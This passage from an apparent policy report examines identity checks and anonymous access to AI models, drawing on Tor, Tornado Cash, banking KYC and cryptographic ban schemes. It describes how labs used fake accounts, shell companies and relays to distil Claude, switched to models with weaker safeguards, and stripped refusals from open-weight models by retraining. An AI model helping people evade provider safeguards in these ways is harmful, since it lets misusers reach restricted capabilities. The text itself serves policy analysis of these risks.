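A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. One of those chips could do that in half a second. The rental could produce about 170 billion such answers, so no threshold that catches training runs would catch a person who asks a chatbot about nerve agents. Egan and Heim explicitly left the use of finished models out of their proposal.

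In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. According to the law firm Blank Rome, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would verify foreign customers' identities, the companies would report foreigners who trained large models with potential for cyber attacks, and the department could restrict access for particular people or countries. The proposal itself (Justia, 2024) would also have covered foreign customers with existing accounts.

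Cloud companies objected to the cost of compliance. They also argued that sophisticated actors would easily deceive them with fake identities, according to the news site The Record. Their prediction fits what Anthropic later found, although the cost gave them a reason to make it.

The proposal never became a binding rule, as far as public trackers show. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the text from March 2025, lists it as not finalised. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the end of the public consultation in April 2024 as the proposal's last step.

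The government has since taken a narrower approach, using export controls. In January 2026 it set conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips to China. One condition requires the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, or about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips at 15,824 units each. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it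 should stop companies from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

A new rule will require data-centre operators to find out who owns their large customers. It could slow a lab that wants to train a model on distilled answers, but it does not give AI providers a reason to ask chat users for a passport.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI began planning checks on organisations in April 2025. Singh reported that an organisation would need a government ID from a supported country to use certain future models, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under that limit, verifying 24,000 organisations in a single quarter would require 24,000 IDs.

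OpenAI now separates business verification from identity verification. According to its *API Organization Verification*, some products require one and some require both. A business provides its legal name, address and tax number. Individual ChatGPT users face fewer checks, though *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI occasionally asks for a government ID and makes no exceptions.

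Anthropic began verifying the identity of some Claude users in April 2026. *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify their identity before using certain capabilities or as part of a routine check. The company requires an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, rejects photocopies and digital IDs, and may ask for a live selfie. An organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number.

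Anthropic can also require account holders to verify their identity when its systems detect signs that they may be reselling Claude or using it from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail. Most customers avoid the check, but Anthropic needs monitoring to decide whom to ask. An unlinkable service would have to check everyone before selling tickets, and customers would then need an anonymous way to prove they had passed.

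An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the IDs and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal obligations, and never to train models. It may have to disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand.

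A successful identity check confirms that a real document matched a live face on a certain day. Verification is therefore good at limiting how many accounts one person can open, but it is less good at preventing someone else from using a verified account later, and it can't show what any user intends to do.

### Vetting people for dangerous capabilities

In trusted access programmes, providers check more than a user's name. They vet people or institutions before giving them restricted capabilities, and keep stricter safeguards for everyone else. These programmes have developed fastest in cyber security, where defenders need many of the same capabilities as attackers.

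OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automatic identity verification for individuals. In April it planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the expansion as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets access to the most sensitive capabilities.

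According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), an individual starts by submitting a photo of a government ID, which Persona also processes for OpenAI. The most capable tools require a further application. A source told Axios that government agencies go through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026).

By May 2026 the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out.

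| Level in May 2026 | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Finding and checking software flaws, analysing malware, and testing repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, mainly defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attack tests on working systems |

OpenAI illustrates the difference between access levels with a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model refused to write a working demonstration of an attack on the flaw and offered defensive help. The model with Trusted Access wrote one for a test server but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber would, because some customers do authorised tests of that kind. For vetted defenders, the safeguards still blocked password theft, the release of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

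OpenAI had trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less, not to be more skilled, so the vetting controlled who had permission to use abilities that the ordinary model already had. This makes a vetted account valuable to a thief. From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins, and organisations could certify that they already had such protection. It combined the highest level of access with stronger verification, limits to approved uses and misuse monitoring.

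Trusted access therefore depends on account-level monitoring after vetting. OpenAI says wider access requires confidence in who the user is, which systems they target and whether they have authorisation. An anonymous credential could prove that someone had passed the vetting, but the provider would still need to know whether a test stayed within its approved scope. The provider could attach a list of approved systems to each session without a name, but a list of one company's servers would often identify the tester.

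Biological research is harder to vet than security testing. A security tester can show written permission from the owner of a computer system, and the provider can check that the requests concern that system. No one can authorise experiments on a virus in the same way, because no one owns it. In 2025 OpenAI described a life-science programme that gives customers a less restricted model only after the company has examined their intended use and their biosafety and security controls. The applicant's institution vouches for the work, but in Anthropic's biological cases the institutions were among the reasons for concern.

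Some evidence suggests that restricting a model to selected customers works better than banning bad accounts. Anthropic saw the Chinese labs try to distil its public models on a large scale, but it saw no attempts on Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. The company might have missed some attempts, and the labs may have had enough to collect from the public models. But selecting each customer individually prevents a relay from opening 20,000 accounts.

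### Who gets shut out, and what can leak

Vetting works best for people with an employer, a registered company and a passport from a supported country. OpenAI warned in 2025 that not all organisations would qualify for verification. An independent researcher can apply for Trusted Access as an individual, but the most permissive model went first to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. A foreign researcher may fail vetting because of where they live, even if their work is harmless and other scientists rely on it.

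Some people fail identity checks because of a technical error. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Chenchaohsun reported that a mismatch in the language of a document had locked their organisation's verification. They said they could not try again with a passport and that support replies seemed automated. A staff member later said a colleague was working on the case. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but such errors will mainly affect people whose documents the software reads badly.

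Identity checks also create new records that criminals want, and victims can't change a stolen face or date of birth as they could a password. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's announcement made some users worry about what might happen to their stored data. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside contractor.

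Anthropic limits this risk by keeping the images off its own systems, so someone who steals Claude conversations doesn't automatically get passport images too. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so a serious breach there could affect customers of both. A provider could reduce the harm by deleting the images after each check and keeping only the result, but that would make it harder to review an appeal or notice the same document in a later application.

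Insiders are a further weakness of identity checks. Someone who works for a hospital or a defence contractor will pass every check and can then misuse their access. Phishing-resistant logins don't help, because the insider is using their own account. Monitoring might reveal a change in behaviour, but the provider has already accepted that this person has a good reason to make alarming requests, which makes misuse harder to distinguish from legitimate work.

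These drawbacks count most against checking everyone. Checking every chat user would create hundreds of millions of sensitive records to find very few dangerous people. A programme for a few thousand security testers creates far fewer records, and its members get something in return for their documents.

### What the law requires

Providers have mostly introduced identity checks by choice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to verify each user's identity. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives examples of possible safeguards, including monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. A provider can monitor inputs and outputs without knowing who the user is.

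European data-protection law limits identity checks, since it allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. A provider that demanded passports from all its users would have to explain why a less intrusive measure would not be enough. It could make that argument more easily for a model that helps with attacks on computer networks than for one that corrects essays.

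California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not generally require them to identify customers or link their sessions. An anonymous service could comply, because the developer can report what a model did without naming the user.

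Federal law in the United States regulates chips and computing power more closely than chat accounts. Sanctions also forbid American companies to serve certain people, which gives them a reason to check names. Congress has considered more specific duties. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill introduced in June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for federal guidance against distillation. The June bill concerns what models can do, and guidance would not by itself require anyone to verify a customer.

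A provider would therefore not break any of these AI laws merely by offering anonymous access. The law could change quickly after a disaster, as Canada's debate over Tumbler Ridge shows.

### Moving to an open-weight model

A misuser who can't pass an identity check can look for a model that doesn't require one. Anthropic saw a similar switch between hosted models when Zhipu tried to distil the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than earlier Claude models. The safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

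Misusers can evade identity checks more completely by running an open-weight model privately. They then have no account to ban, and they can remove the model's refusals by further training. How much this helps them depends on how much capability they give up.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, but the gap still matters for difficult work, such as Buterin's cryptographic code. The Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their own open-weight models, yet they secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude. They would have had little reason to do this if their own models had been as good. However, they were partly trying to collect training data, so this doesn't show how large the gap is.

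Distillation also narrows the gap. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could help with dangerous work in biology or cyber security even if few of the answers concerned those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The new model does not inherit the original's safeguards. False accounts can therefore increase risk twice, first by letting a lab use a restricted model and later by helping it release a similar one without restrictions. The November export rule may slow this by making it harder for Chinese labs to rent computing power.

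If open-weight models take *g* months to match a hosted model, an identity check on that model can keep a determined person from getting its abilities for at most about *g* months. A six-month delay helps in cyber security because vetted defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. It helps less against a state weapons programme that has years to work and can afford its own hardware. A check is most likely to stop an impatient individual without money or expertise, unless stolen access remains cheaper than a legitimate subscription.

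## What Tor and anonymous payments show

Anonymous networks and anonymous payments existed decades before AI chatbots. Their history is evidence of how much abuse anonymity attracts and how businesses respond to it.

### A path through three relays

Tor, short for "the onion router", sends internet connections through volunteer-run relays. Suppose a woman in Cairo uses it to read a foreign newspaper. Her browser picks three relays, agrees on a separate key with each, and wraps her request in three layers of encryption.

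1. The entry relay sees her network address. It removes the outer layer, which reveals only the address of the middle relay.
2. The middle relay removes the next layer and learns only the address of the exit relay.
3. The exit relay removes the last layer and connects to the newspaper, which sees the exit's address instead of hers.

Tor's entry relay can identify the user and its exit relay can identify the site she is visiting, but no relay can identify both. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson (2004), who describe the design in *Tor*, admit that an observer at both ends can defeat it. The relays pass data on with little delay so that web pages load quickly, which preserves the timing patterns that let the observer match the traffic entering Tor with the traffic leaving it.

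If an observer notes whether her connection is busy or idle in each of 20 seconds, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, about a million. If everyone's traffic were random, another reader's connection would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching hers. Real traffic is less random, so the observer needs to watch for longer. Tor's designers left out delays and dummy traffic, which funion's mixnet uses against this attack, because they judged them too burdensome.

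Someone who runs relays can also end up as both the entry and the exit by chance. An attacker with *m* of *N* relays sees both ends of about (*m* ÷ *N*)² of the traffic, so 100 relays in 1,000 would expose 1 percent. *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (Perry, 2023) shows how active attackers can expose more. A hostile entry relay marks the data, a hostile exit looks for the mark, and together they break every connection that lacks it. The user's software keeps trying until it reaches a hostile exit, so the attacker exposes everyone who started at a hostile entry, or 10 percent in the same example. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a related method to help the FBI unmask Tor users. Tor's developers have since fixed the flaw that the researchers used.

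An AI provider sits at one end of the Tor path. A government that can order the provider to hand over its timing records, and can watch a customer's home connection, can match the two without controlling any relays. *Whisper Leak* showed that chat traffic also has a distinctive timing pattern.

### How much Tor use is harmful

Inverse put the number of daily Tor users at about two million in 2020, and the Tor Project, the non-profit that develops the software, has generally estimated a few million since. The project can't count people, so it estimates the number from how often Tor software downloads the list of relays.

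Tor can hide websites as well as readers. These hidden sites, called onion services, include newspapers and drug markets. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, used visits to them as a rough measure of harm. They used data from Tor's entry relays, which shows a user's country and whether the user is visiting an onion service or browsing ordinary sites, but not which site. They then grouped countries by Freedom House's ratings of political freedom.

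| Country's rating | Average daily share of Tor users who connected to onion services |
|---|---|
| Free | 7.8 percent |
| Partly free | 6.7 percent |
| Not free | 4.8 percent |
| All countries | 6.7 percent |

The Tor Project replied that the study treated every onion service as illicit and everything else as legitimate, although Facebook, the BBC and the New York Times all ran onion versions of their sites. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner accepts that some onion services do good but argues that most of the traffic goes to harmful ones. Other surveys partly support him. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* reports that a 2013 analysis found child sexual abuse material on 206 of 1,171 onion services, or 17.6 percent, and that a study of visits found these sites were the most popular. Counts of visits can include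 police and automated crawlers, so they don't measure how many people went looking for the material.

The averages also give each country equal weight on each day. Lindner names Liechtenstein and New Zealand among small countries with unusually high shares. If one country has 100,000 users with a share of 5 percent, and another has 1,000 users with a share of 15 percent, the average of the two shares is 10 percent, but the share across all users is 5.1 percent.

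Harmful use is about three percentage points more common in free countries than in unfree ones, and in every group more than nine in ten users were browsing the ordinary web. Still, Jardine's point to Inverse about who bears the harm is serious. The free countries where harmful use is more common also host most of Tor's relays, while many of the people who gain most live in Iran, Russia and China.

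### The dispute over 94 percent

Cloudflare published a much more alarming figure in 2016, based on traffic to the websites it protects. In *The Trouble with Tor*, its chief executive, Prince, wrote that 94 percent of the requests the company saw from Tor were malicious, meaning automated requests such as comment spam, attempts to guess passwords and scans for software flaws. He also estimated that 18 percent of the world's email spam began with a program that collected addresses through Tor.

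The study of onion services would have counted all of this as legitimate, because these programs visit ordinary websites. Cloudflare's figure does not cover drug markets, so neither number measures the total share of harmful use.

In *The Trouble with CloudFlare*, the Tor Project called the 94 percent figure unlikely and suspected that Cloudflare labelled all traffic from a network address as malicious once that address had sent any spam. Prince told eWEEK that he did not mean 94 percent of users were bad, because a few attackers can send many requests.

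Arithmetic supports his point, since 1 percent of users could send enough requests to make 94 percent of the total malicious. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 Tor users each send 100 harmless requests in a day, while the other ten run attack programs. To reach 94 percent, each program would have to send about 155,000 requests that day, or fewer than two a second.

Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, reported in 2015 that about one in 380 requests from Tor was malicious, compared with one in 11,500 from elsewhere. The Tor rate, 0.26 percent, is less than a three-hundredth of Cloudflare's figure, although both companies counted requests. They had different customers and probably defined attacks differently, but neither published enough to explain the difference. Akamai also found that visitors from Tor were about as likely as others to buy something.

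In Akamai's data, a Tor request was 30 times as likely to be an attack as a non-Tor request, but Tor carried so little traffic that nearly all attacks came from elsewhere. The cryptographer Bernstein (2016) concluded from these figures that blocking Tor was "more than 98% ineffective as a security strategy". An anonymous service can therefore have a high rate of abuse and still account for little of the total. Anyone who publishes figures on anonymous AI use should give both the rate of abuse and the share of total abuse, and state whether they count people or queries.

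### Blocked by association

Website owners mostly looked at the rate of abuse. Prince reported that far more Cloudflare customers had manually blocked Tor's addresses than had manually allowed them. In a 2016 study, 3.67 percent of the 1,000 most popular sites blocked Tor users from loading their home pages. A 2017 study found that about a fifth of 500 popular sites treated Tor users worse than other users.

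Some of this happened automatically, because everyone who leaves Tor through the same exit shares its address and its reputation. If an exit serves 1,000 people a day and one in 10,000 is an abuser, the chance that it goes 30 days without serving an abuser is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The Tor Project cites a study in which a Tor address typically took about 30 days to acquire a bad reputation, and then kept it until the study ended.

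Blocking Tor can also keep out useful contributions, a loss that site owners seldom see. Wikipedia bans edits through Tor, but thousands have slipped past the ban. NYU Tandon's *Tor users* reports that researchers found these edits as valuable as those of other groups of editors. Those groups were other unregistered editors and newcomers, and Tor users' edits were still undone more often than average. People who found a gap in the ban may also not be typical of those it kept out.

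A provider that blocks an anonymous AI relay cuts off all the relay's customers, just as a website that blocks a Tor exit cuts off everyone using that exit. Dingledine and colleagues, who invented Tor, foresaw this problem and called the abuse of exits unsolved. They also warned that abuse drives away respectable users, which leaves the remaining users with a smaller crowd to hide in.

### CAPTCHAs and tokens

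As a milder alternative to a ban, Cloudflare let customers set a rule for Tor as they would for a country. Only its larger customers could block Tor completely, but others could require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The Tor Project complained that users faced endless loops of puzzles, many of which required English, and that people who paid for internet access by the minute gave up. It advised site owners to admit Tor traffic or switch providers, according to SecurityWeek's *Tor Urges Sites to Switch CDNs*.

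Cloudflare could have shown Tor users fewer CAPTCHAs by recognising them across sites, but Prince rejected that because it would have ended their anonymity. His engineers proposed blind-signed tokens instead, and the idea became Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare supported from 2017. After a person solves one CAPTCHA, their browser receives 30 tokens and uses one each time a site would have shown another CAPTCHA.

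Tokens make it more expensive to send many requests. The attack program that sends 155,000 requests a day would need about 5,170 solved CAPTCHAs, which would take one person more than 14 hours at ten seconds each. But businesses that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs charge a few dollars per thousand, so an attacker could buy all of them for perhaps $15. That price stops a spammer who earns almost nothing per message, but it would hardly deter a criminal who expects to find a bank's password.

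The tokens can't be used to detect misuse within a single request, because a person who wants one dangerous answer uses one token, just as an honest customer does. As with AI tickets, a site that ejects an abuser will still accept the abuser's next token.

### The perfect ransom

Anonymous payments raised the same issues earlier. In Scientific American (1992), David Chaum, who invented blind signatures, described a system in which people would give each organisation a different pseudonym and pay in untraceable electronic cash, so that nobody could compile a dossier on them. DigiCash, a company he founded, sold such a system to a few banks and went bankrupt in 1998.

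By then cryptographers had identified a serious drawback of anonymous payments. *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes* (von Solms and Naccache, 1992) retells a Japanese kidnapping from the early 1970s. A man opened a bank account under a false name, kidnapped a television actor's baby and demanded 5 million yen, payable into the account. Police had the bank's central computer report cash withdrawals as they happened, stationed officers near the cash machines, and caught him when he used his card.

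With blind signatures, the authors point out, he could have avoided the bank altogether:

1. He picks random numbers for the banknotes, blinds them, and posts the blinded numbers to the authorities with his threat.
2. The bank signs them and prints the signatures in a newspaper.
3. He buys the newspaper, removes the blinding and has valid money that nobody can recognise when he spends it.

The false name did not protect him, because one account linked the ransom to the withdrawal. Blind signatures remove that link, as they do for an AI customer's questions. *Efficient Scalable Fair Cash with Off-line Extortion Prevention* (Petersen and Poupard, 1997) was one of the papers that responded by proposing digital cash whose anonymity an authority could lift.

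Large-scale digital extortion did arrive, but the money it used was much less private. Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and sell the key, mostly demand Bitcoin, which records every payment in public under pseudonyms. After the Colonial Pipeline company paid 75 bitcoins in 2021, American investigators traced the payment and recovered 63.7 of them. The gangs have prospered anyway, often from countries that don't extradite them. The crime didn't require perfect anonymity, and traceable payments still gave the police leads.

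A kidnapper could force an AI company to sign tickets in the same way, but the tickets would only let him ask a model questions. Unless tickets become easy to resell, extortionists have little reason to want them.

### Privacy coins and Tornado Cash

Bitcoin's public record led others to build more private currencies. Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount, and Zcash lets users hide them with zero-knowledge proofs. Regulators have pressured the exchanges where people convert these coins into ordinary money. Binance, the largest exchange, dropped Monero in 2024. From July 2027, an EU regulation will ban crypto companies from handling such coins or offering anonymous accounts. People can still hold and send the coins themselves.

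Tornado Cash gives Ethereum users similar privacy. They deposit a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a smart contract. Each can later withdraw the same sum to a fresh address by proving, in zero knowledge, that one of the deposits was theirs. The anonymity set is everyone who has deposited that amount. Crapis and Buterin's usage credits use the same parts, with AI queries in place of withdrawals.

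The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blacklisted Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. It said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). That was roughly all the money that had passed through it. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, could tie about $1.5 billion to crime, or a fifth of the total. The Treasury's more specific claim was that Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, had laundered over $455 million, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

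Six Tornado Cash users, funded by the exchange Coinbase, sued over the sanctions and won on appeal in November 2024 in the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). The law lets the government block foreigners' property, but the judges held that smart contracts that nobody can change are not property, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*. A lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeal judges answered that a vending machine has an owner, whereas even Tornado Cash's developers could not control the contracts.

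The Treasury did not appeal. It lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", though OFAC (2025) kept one individual on the list.

The people behind these services have fared worse than the software. A Dutch court convicted one Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but deadlocked on the money laundering and sanctions violation charges. Roman Sterlingov received 12 and a half years for running Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service that held its customers' coins. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld his conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer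 Conviction*.

American rules affecting customers have loosened. According to Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*, the Treasury's financial-crimes agency, FinCEN, withdrew a proposal in 2024 that would have made banks and money-service businesses verify and report customers who deal with privately held crypto wallets. According to Blockworks' *FinCEN seeks tighter controls on crypto mixing services*, the agency had also proposed in 2023 that financial companies report any payment they suspected of passing through a mixer. It later dropped that proposal too. As of late 2026, an American may use Tornado Cash, but anyone who operates or profits from such a service risks prison.

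Whether a court can intervene in an anonymous AI service depends largely on who controls each part of it. A smart contract that holds customers' deposits could have no owner, like Tornado Cash. But the Open Anonymity Project's station has an operator with an OpenRouter account, and the model runs on a company's servers, so a court could give orders to the operator or the company. In the early 2000s, a German court forced the operators of the Java Anon Proxy, an anonymity service from the same period as Tor, to add a backdoor.

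### What banks catch by checking customers

Banks have decades of experience with KYC and with software that flags suspicious payments. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. The 19 banks spent $2.4 billion, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports.

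| Stage | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | | 16,000,000 |
| Reports filed | 4 percent of alerts | 640,000 |
| Reports that drew a follow-up | 4 percent of reports | About 26,000 |

On these figures, about one alert in 600 led to any visible interest from the police. The true value of the reports is higher, since investigators also search old ones without telling the bank, and the banks, which want lighter rules, have a reason to understate it. The spending also covers other duties, so dividing the whole $2.4 billion by the number of reports would overstate the cost of each one.

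Anti-money-laundering checks look ineffective when measured by the money seized. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the criminal money that moves through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. The seizure rate doesn't measure deterrence. Some criminals presumably avoid banks or pay launderers a large fee because of the checks, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

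The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks directly by posing as would-be customers and sending more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. A shell company lets its real owner open a bank account in the company's name, so even a careful bank's checks can fail if the firm that set up the company was careless. MiniMax used a shell company against Anthropic in the same way.

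Governments seem to accept part of this criticism. On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed judging banks' anti-money-laundering programmes by their effectiveness rather than their technical compliance, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Regulators would focus more on serious failures and less on minor ones. The US government is also investigating "debanking", the closure of customers' accounts, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). A bank that fears a fine has reason to drop a customer who only looks risky, and critics of Canada's chatbot bill expect AI companies to behave the same way.

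An AI provider would have one advantage over a bank, because a prompt reveals much more about its purpose than a payment does. But weapons builders are much rarer than tax evaders, fraudsters and drug dealers, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones by even more than they do in banking.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Tor's relays only carry traffic, most of which they can't read, and their defenders can say that the destination website can still refuse a visitor. A model provider is in the same position as that website, and its own model generates the answer. The provider therefore has more responsibility than a relay, but also more control.

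| | Tor | Tornado Cash | Unlinkable inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the anonymous user gets | A connection | Money at a new address | An answer that the provider's model writes |
| Who can refuse | The website | Nobody, once the contract is running | The provider, after reading the prompt |
| What serious abuse needs | Often thousands of requests | Repeated large deposits | Sometimes one answer |
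| What remains for investigators | Website logs with an exit's address | A permanent public record of deposits and withdrawals | The text, for as long as the provider keeps it |

Cloudflare resorted to judging Tor users by their shared address partly because a request to load a page looks the same whether it comes from a reader or from a program that copies the site. A prompt usually contains more evidence of what the user wants, so an AI provider can refuse a request for a nerve agent and still serve other customers who connect through the same relay. It therefore has less excuse than a website for blocking everyone, but it loses this advantage with the innocent-looking fragments that Sun and colleagues studied.

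Limits on volume would also hinder some kinds of AI misuse. Moving $455 million through Tornado Cash in deposits of 100 ether, at $3,000 per ether, would take about 1,500 deposits, and each would give an analyst another chance to match times and amounts. Spammers and labs that distil models also work in bulk, so a cost per ticket would slow them, as a cost per account does. It would not stop somebody who needs five answers about a pathogen. The record of Tor and mixers is therefore little reassurance about biological misuse, which worries providers most.

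Investigators would also have less evidence after a crime. Blockchain records are permanent, so prosecutors could use them against Sterlingov years after Bitcoin Fog opened. An unlinkable query leaves no public record, so nothing may remain once the provider deletes the text. A provider could keep anonymous prompts longer because they aren't linked to named accounts, but people who put identifying facts in their prompts would lose some of their protection.

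Tor's designers also argued that their network enabled no new kind of abuse, because spammers could already use thousands of badly configured computers. A similar argument applies to anonymous AI, at least for tasks that open-weight models or stolen keys do well, because people who want to misuse AI can already use those instead.

Someone who logs in to a website through Tor hides their location from the site, but the site still recognises the account and can ban it. An AI provider that accepted Tor connections and untraceable payments for pseudonymous accounts could likewise ban an account without needing to know who owns it. However, activity linked to a lasting alias could eventually reveal the person behind it.

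Tor's benefits are harder to reproduce for AI use because many of the people with most to gain from anonymous browsing live in China, Russia and Iran, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. A relay that hides a customer's country would let in both dissidents and state laboratories from those countries, and the provider could tell them apart only by their prompts.

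## Cryptographic designs that keep anonymity and allow bans

A website that blocks a Tor exit shuts out everyone behind it because it can't single out the abuser. Cryptographers have spent about two decades on systems that would let a website exclude one anonymous visitor and keep the rest. Most of these systems are for wikis, forums and payments, so their value to an AI provider is largely a matter of inference. Four questions help to compare them:

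1. Can the provider exclude a misuser, so that the same person can't return with a new key?
2. Can it use evidence from several sessions?
3. Can anyone find out who a user is?
4. Who decides what counts as misuse?

The provider of an ordinary account can ban the user, link any number of the user's sessions and often identify the person. It alone decides what counts as misuse. Simple blind-signed tickets prevent anyone from identifying the user, but they also prevent the provider from linking sessions or enforcing a ban beyond a single session.

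### A deposit that the provider can burn

Crapis and Buterin propose that each customer post a policy stake in addition to the deposit that pays for calls. If a prompt breaks the provider's rules, for example by asking how to build a weapon, the provider reports the call's nullifier to the smart contract, which burns the stake by sending it to an address that nobody can spend from. The provider gains nothing from the burn, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. The contract records every burn publicly, so outsiders can count them.

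Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether a burn was fair because they would need to read the prompt, and publishing it could expose the customer or spread a dangerous request. Crapis and Buterin make this evidence optional.

The post also doesn't explain how the contract would identify which stake to burn, since a nullifier doesn't reveal which deposit paid for the call. One fix would be to publish the offending nullifiers as a kind of blocklist and make customers prove, before each call and before any withdrawal, that none of the listed nullifiers is theirs. The offender could then never recover the stake.

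A wealthy misuser can treat lost stakes as the price of getting answers. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of attempts to get a dangerous answer, and the misuser loses a $100 stake each time. Each answer then costs $400 in lost stakes on average, and ten answers cost $4,000. That would deter a curious teenager but not a weapons programme. A $10,000 stake would raise the price of ten answers to $400,000, but few honest customers could afford the stake, and those who could would risk losing it with every query. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless query in 10,000, a customer who sends 500 has about a 5 percent chance of losing the stake.

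The stake works best against people who need many identities. A participant in the online discussion pointed out that spammers would have to lock up money for each identity.

### Proving "I am not banned"

A ban can stop a rich misuser if the person can't come back under another identity. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in *Nymble*, designed a system of bans for websites such as Wikipedia, which would otherwise block Tor completely. It works in four steps:

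1. Once a day, the user connects directly to a pseudonym manager, which sees the user's network address and issues a pseudonym for it. The same address gets the same pseudonym all day.
2. The user connects through Tor to a separate nymble manager, shows the pseudonym and names a website. The manager returns a series of one-time passes called nymbles, for example one for each five-minute period, or 288 for the day.
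3. The user shows the website the current nymble. The website can't tell which nymbles belong to the same person.
4. If the user misbehaves, the website sends the nymble to the nymble manager and receives a seed. With the seed, it can recognise and refuse that user's nymbles for the rest of the day.

A one-way calculation produces each seed from the one before. The website can therefore calculate later seeds but not earlier ones, so the user's earlier visits stay unlinkable. Tsang and colleagues argue that a website can then safely ban people for any reason, because a ban reveals nothing about their past. An AI provider would need the same freedom, because deciding whether a prompt breaks a usage policy takes judgement, whereas a ticket spent twice can be detected mathematically.

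A Nymble login takes the server about a millisecond, while Tsang and colleagues estimate that an older method would take tens of seconds with 1,000 people on the blocklist. But Nymble's two managers could together work out who visits which website. A ban also lasts only until the end of the day, and a user can escape it sooner by changing network address.

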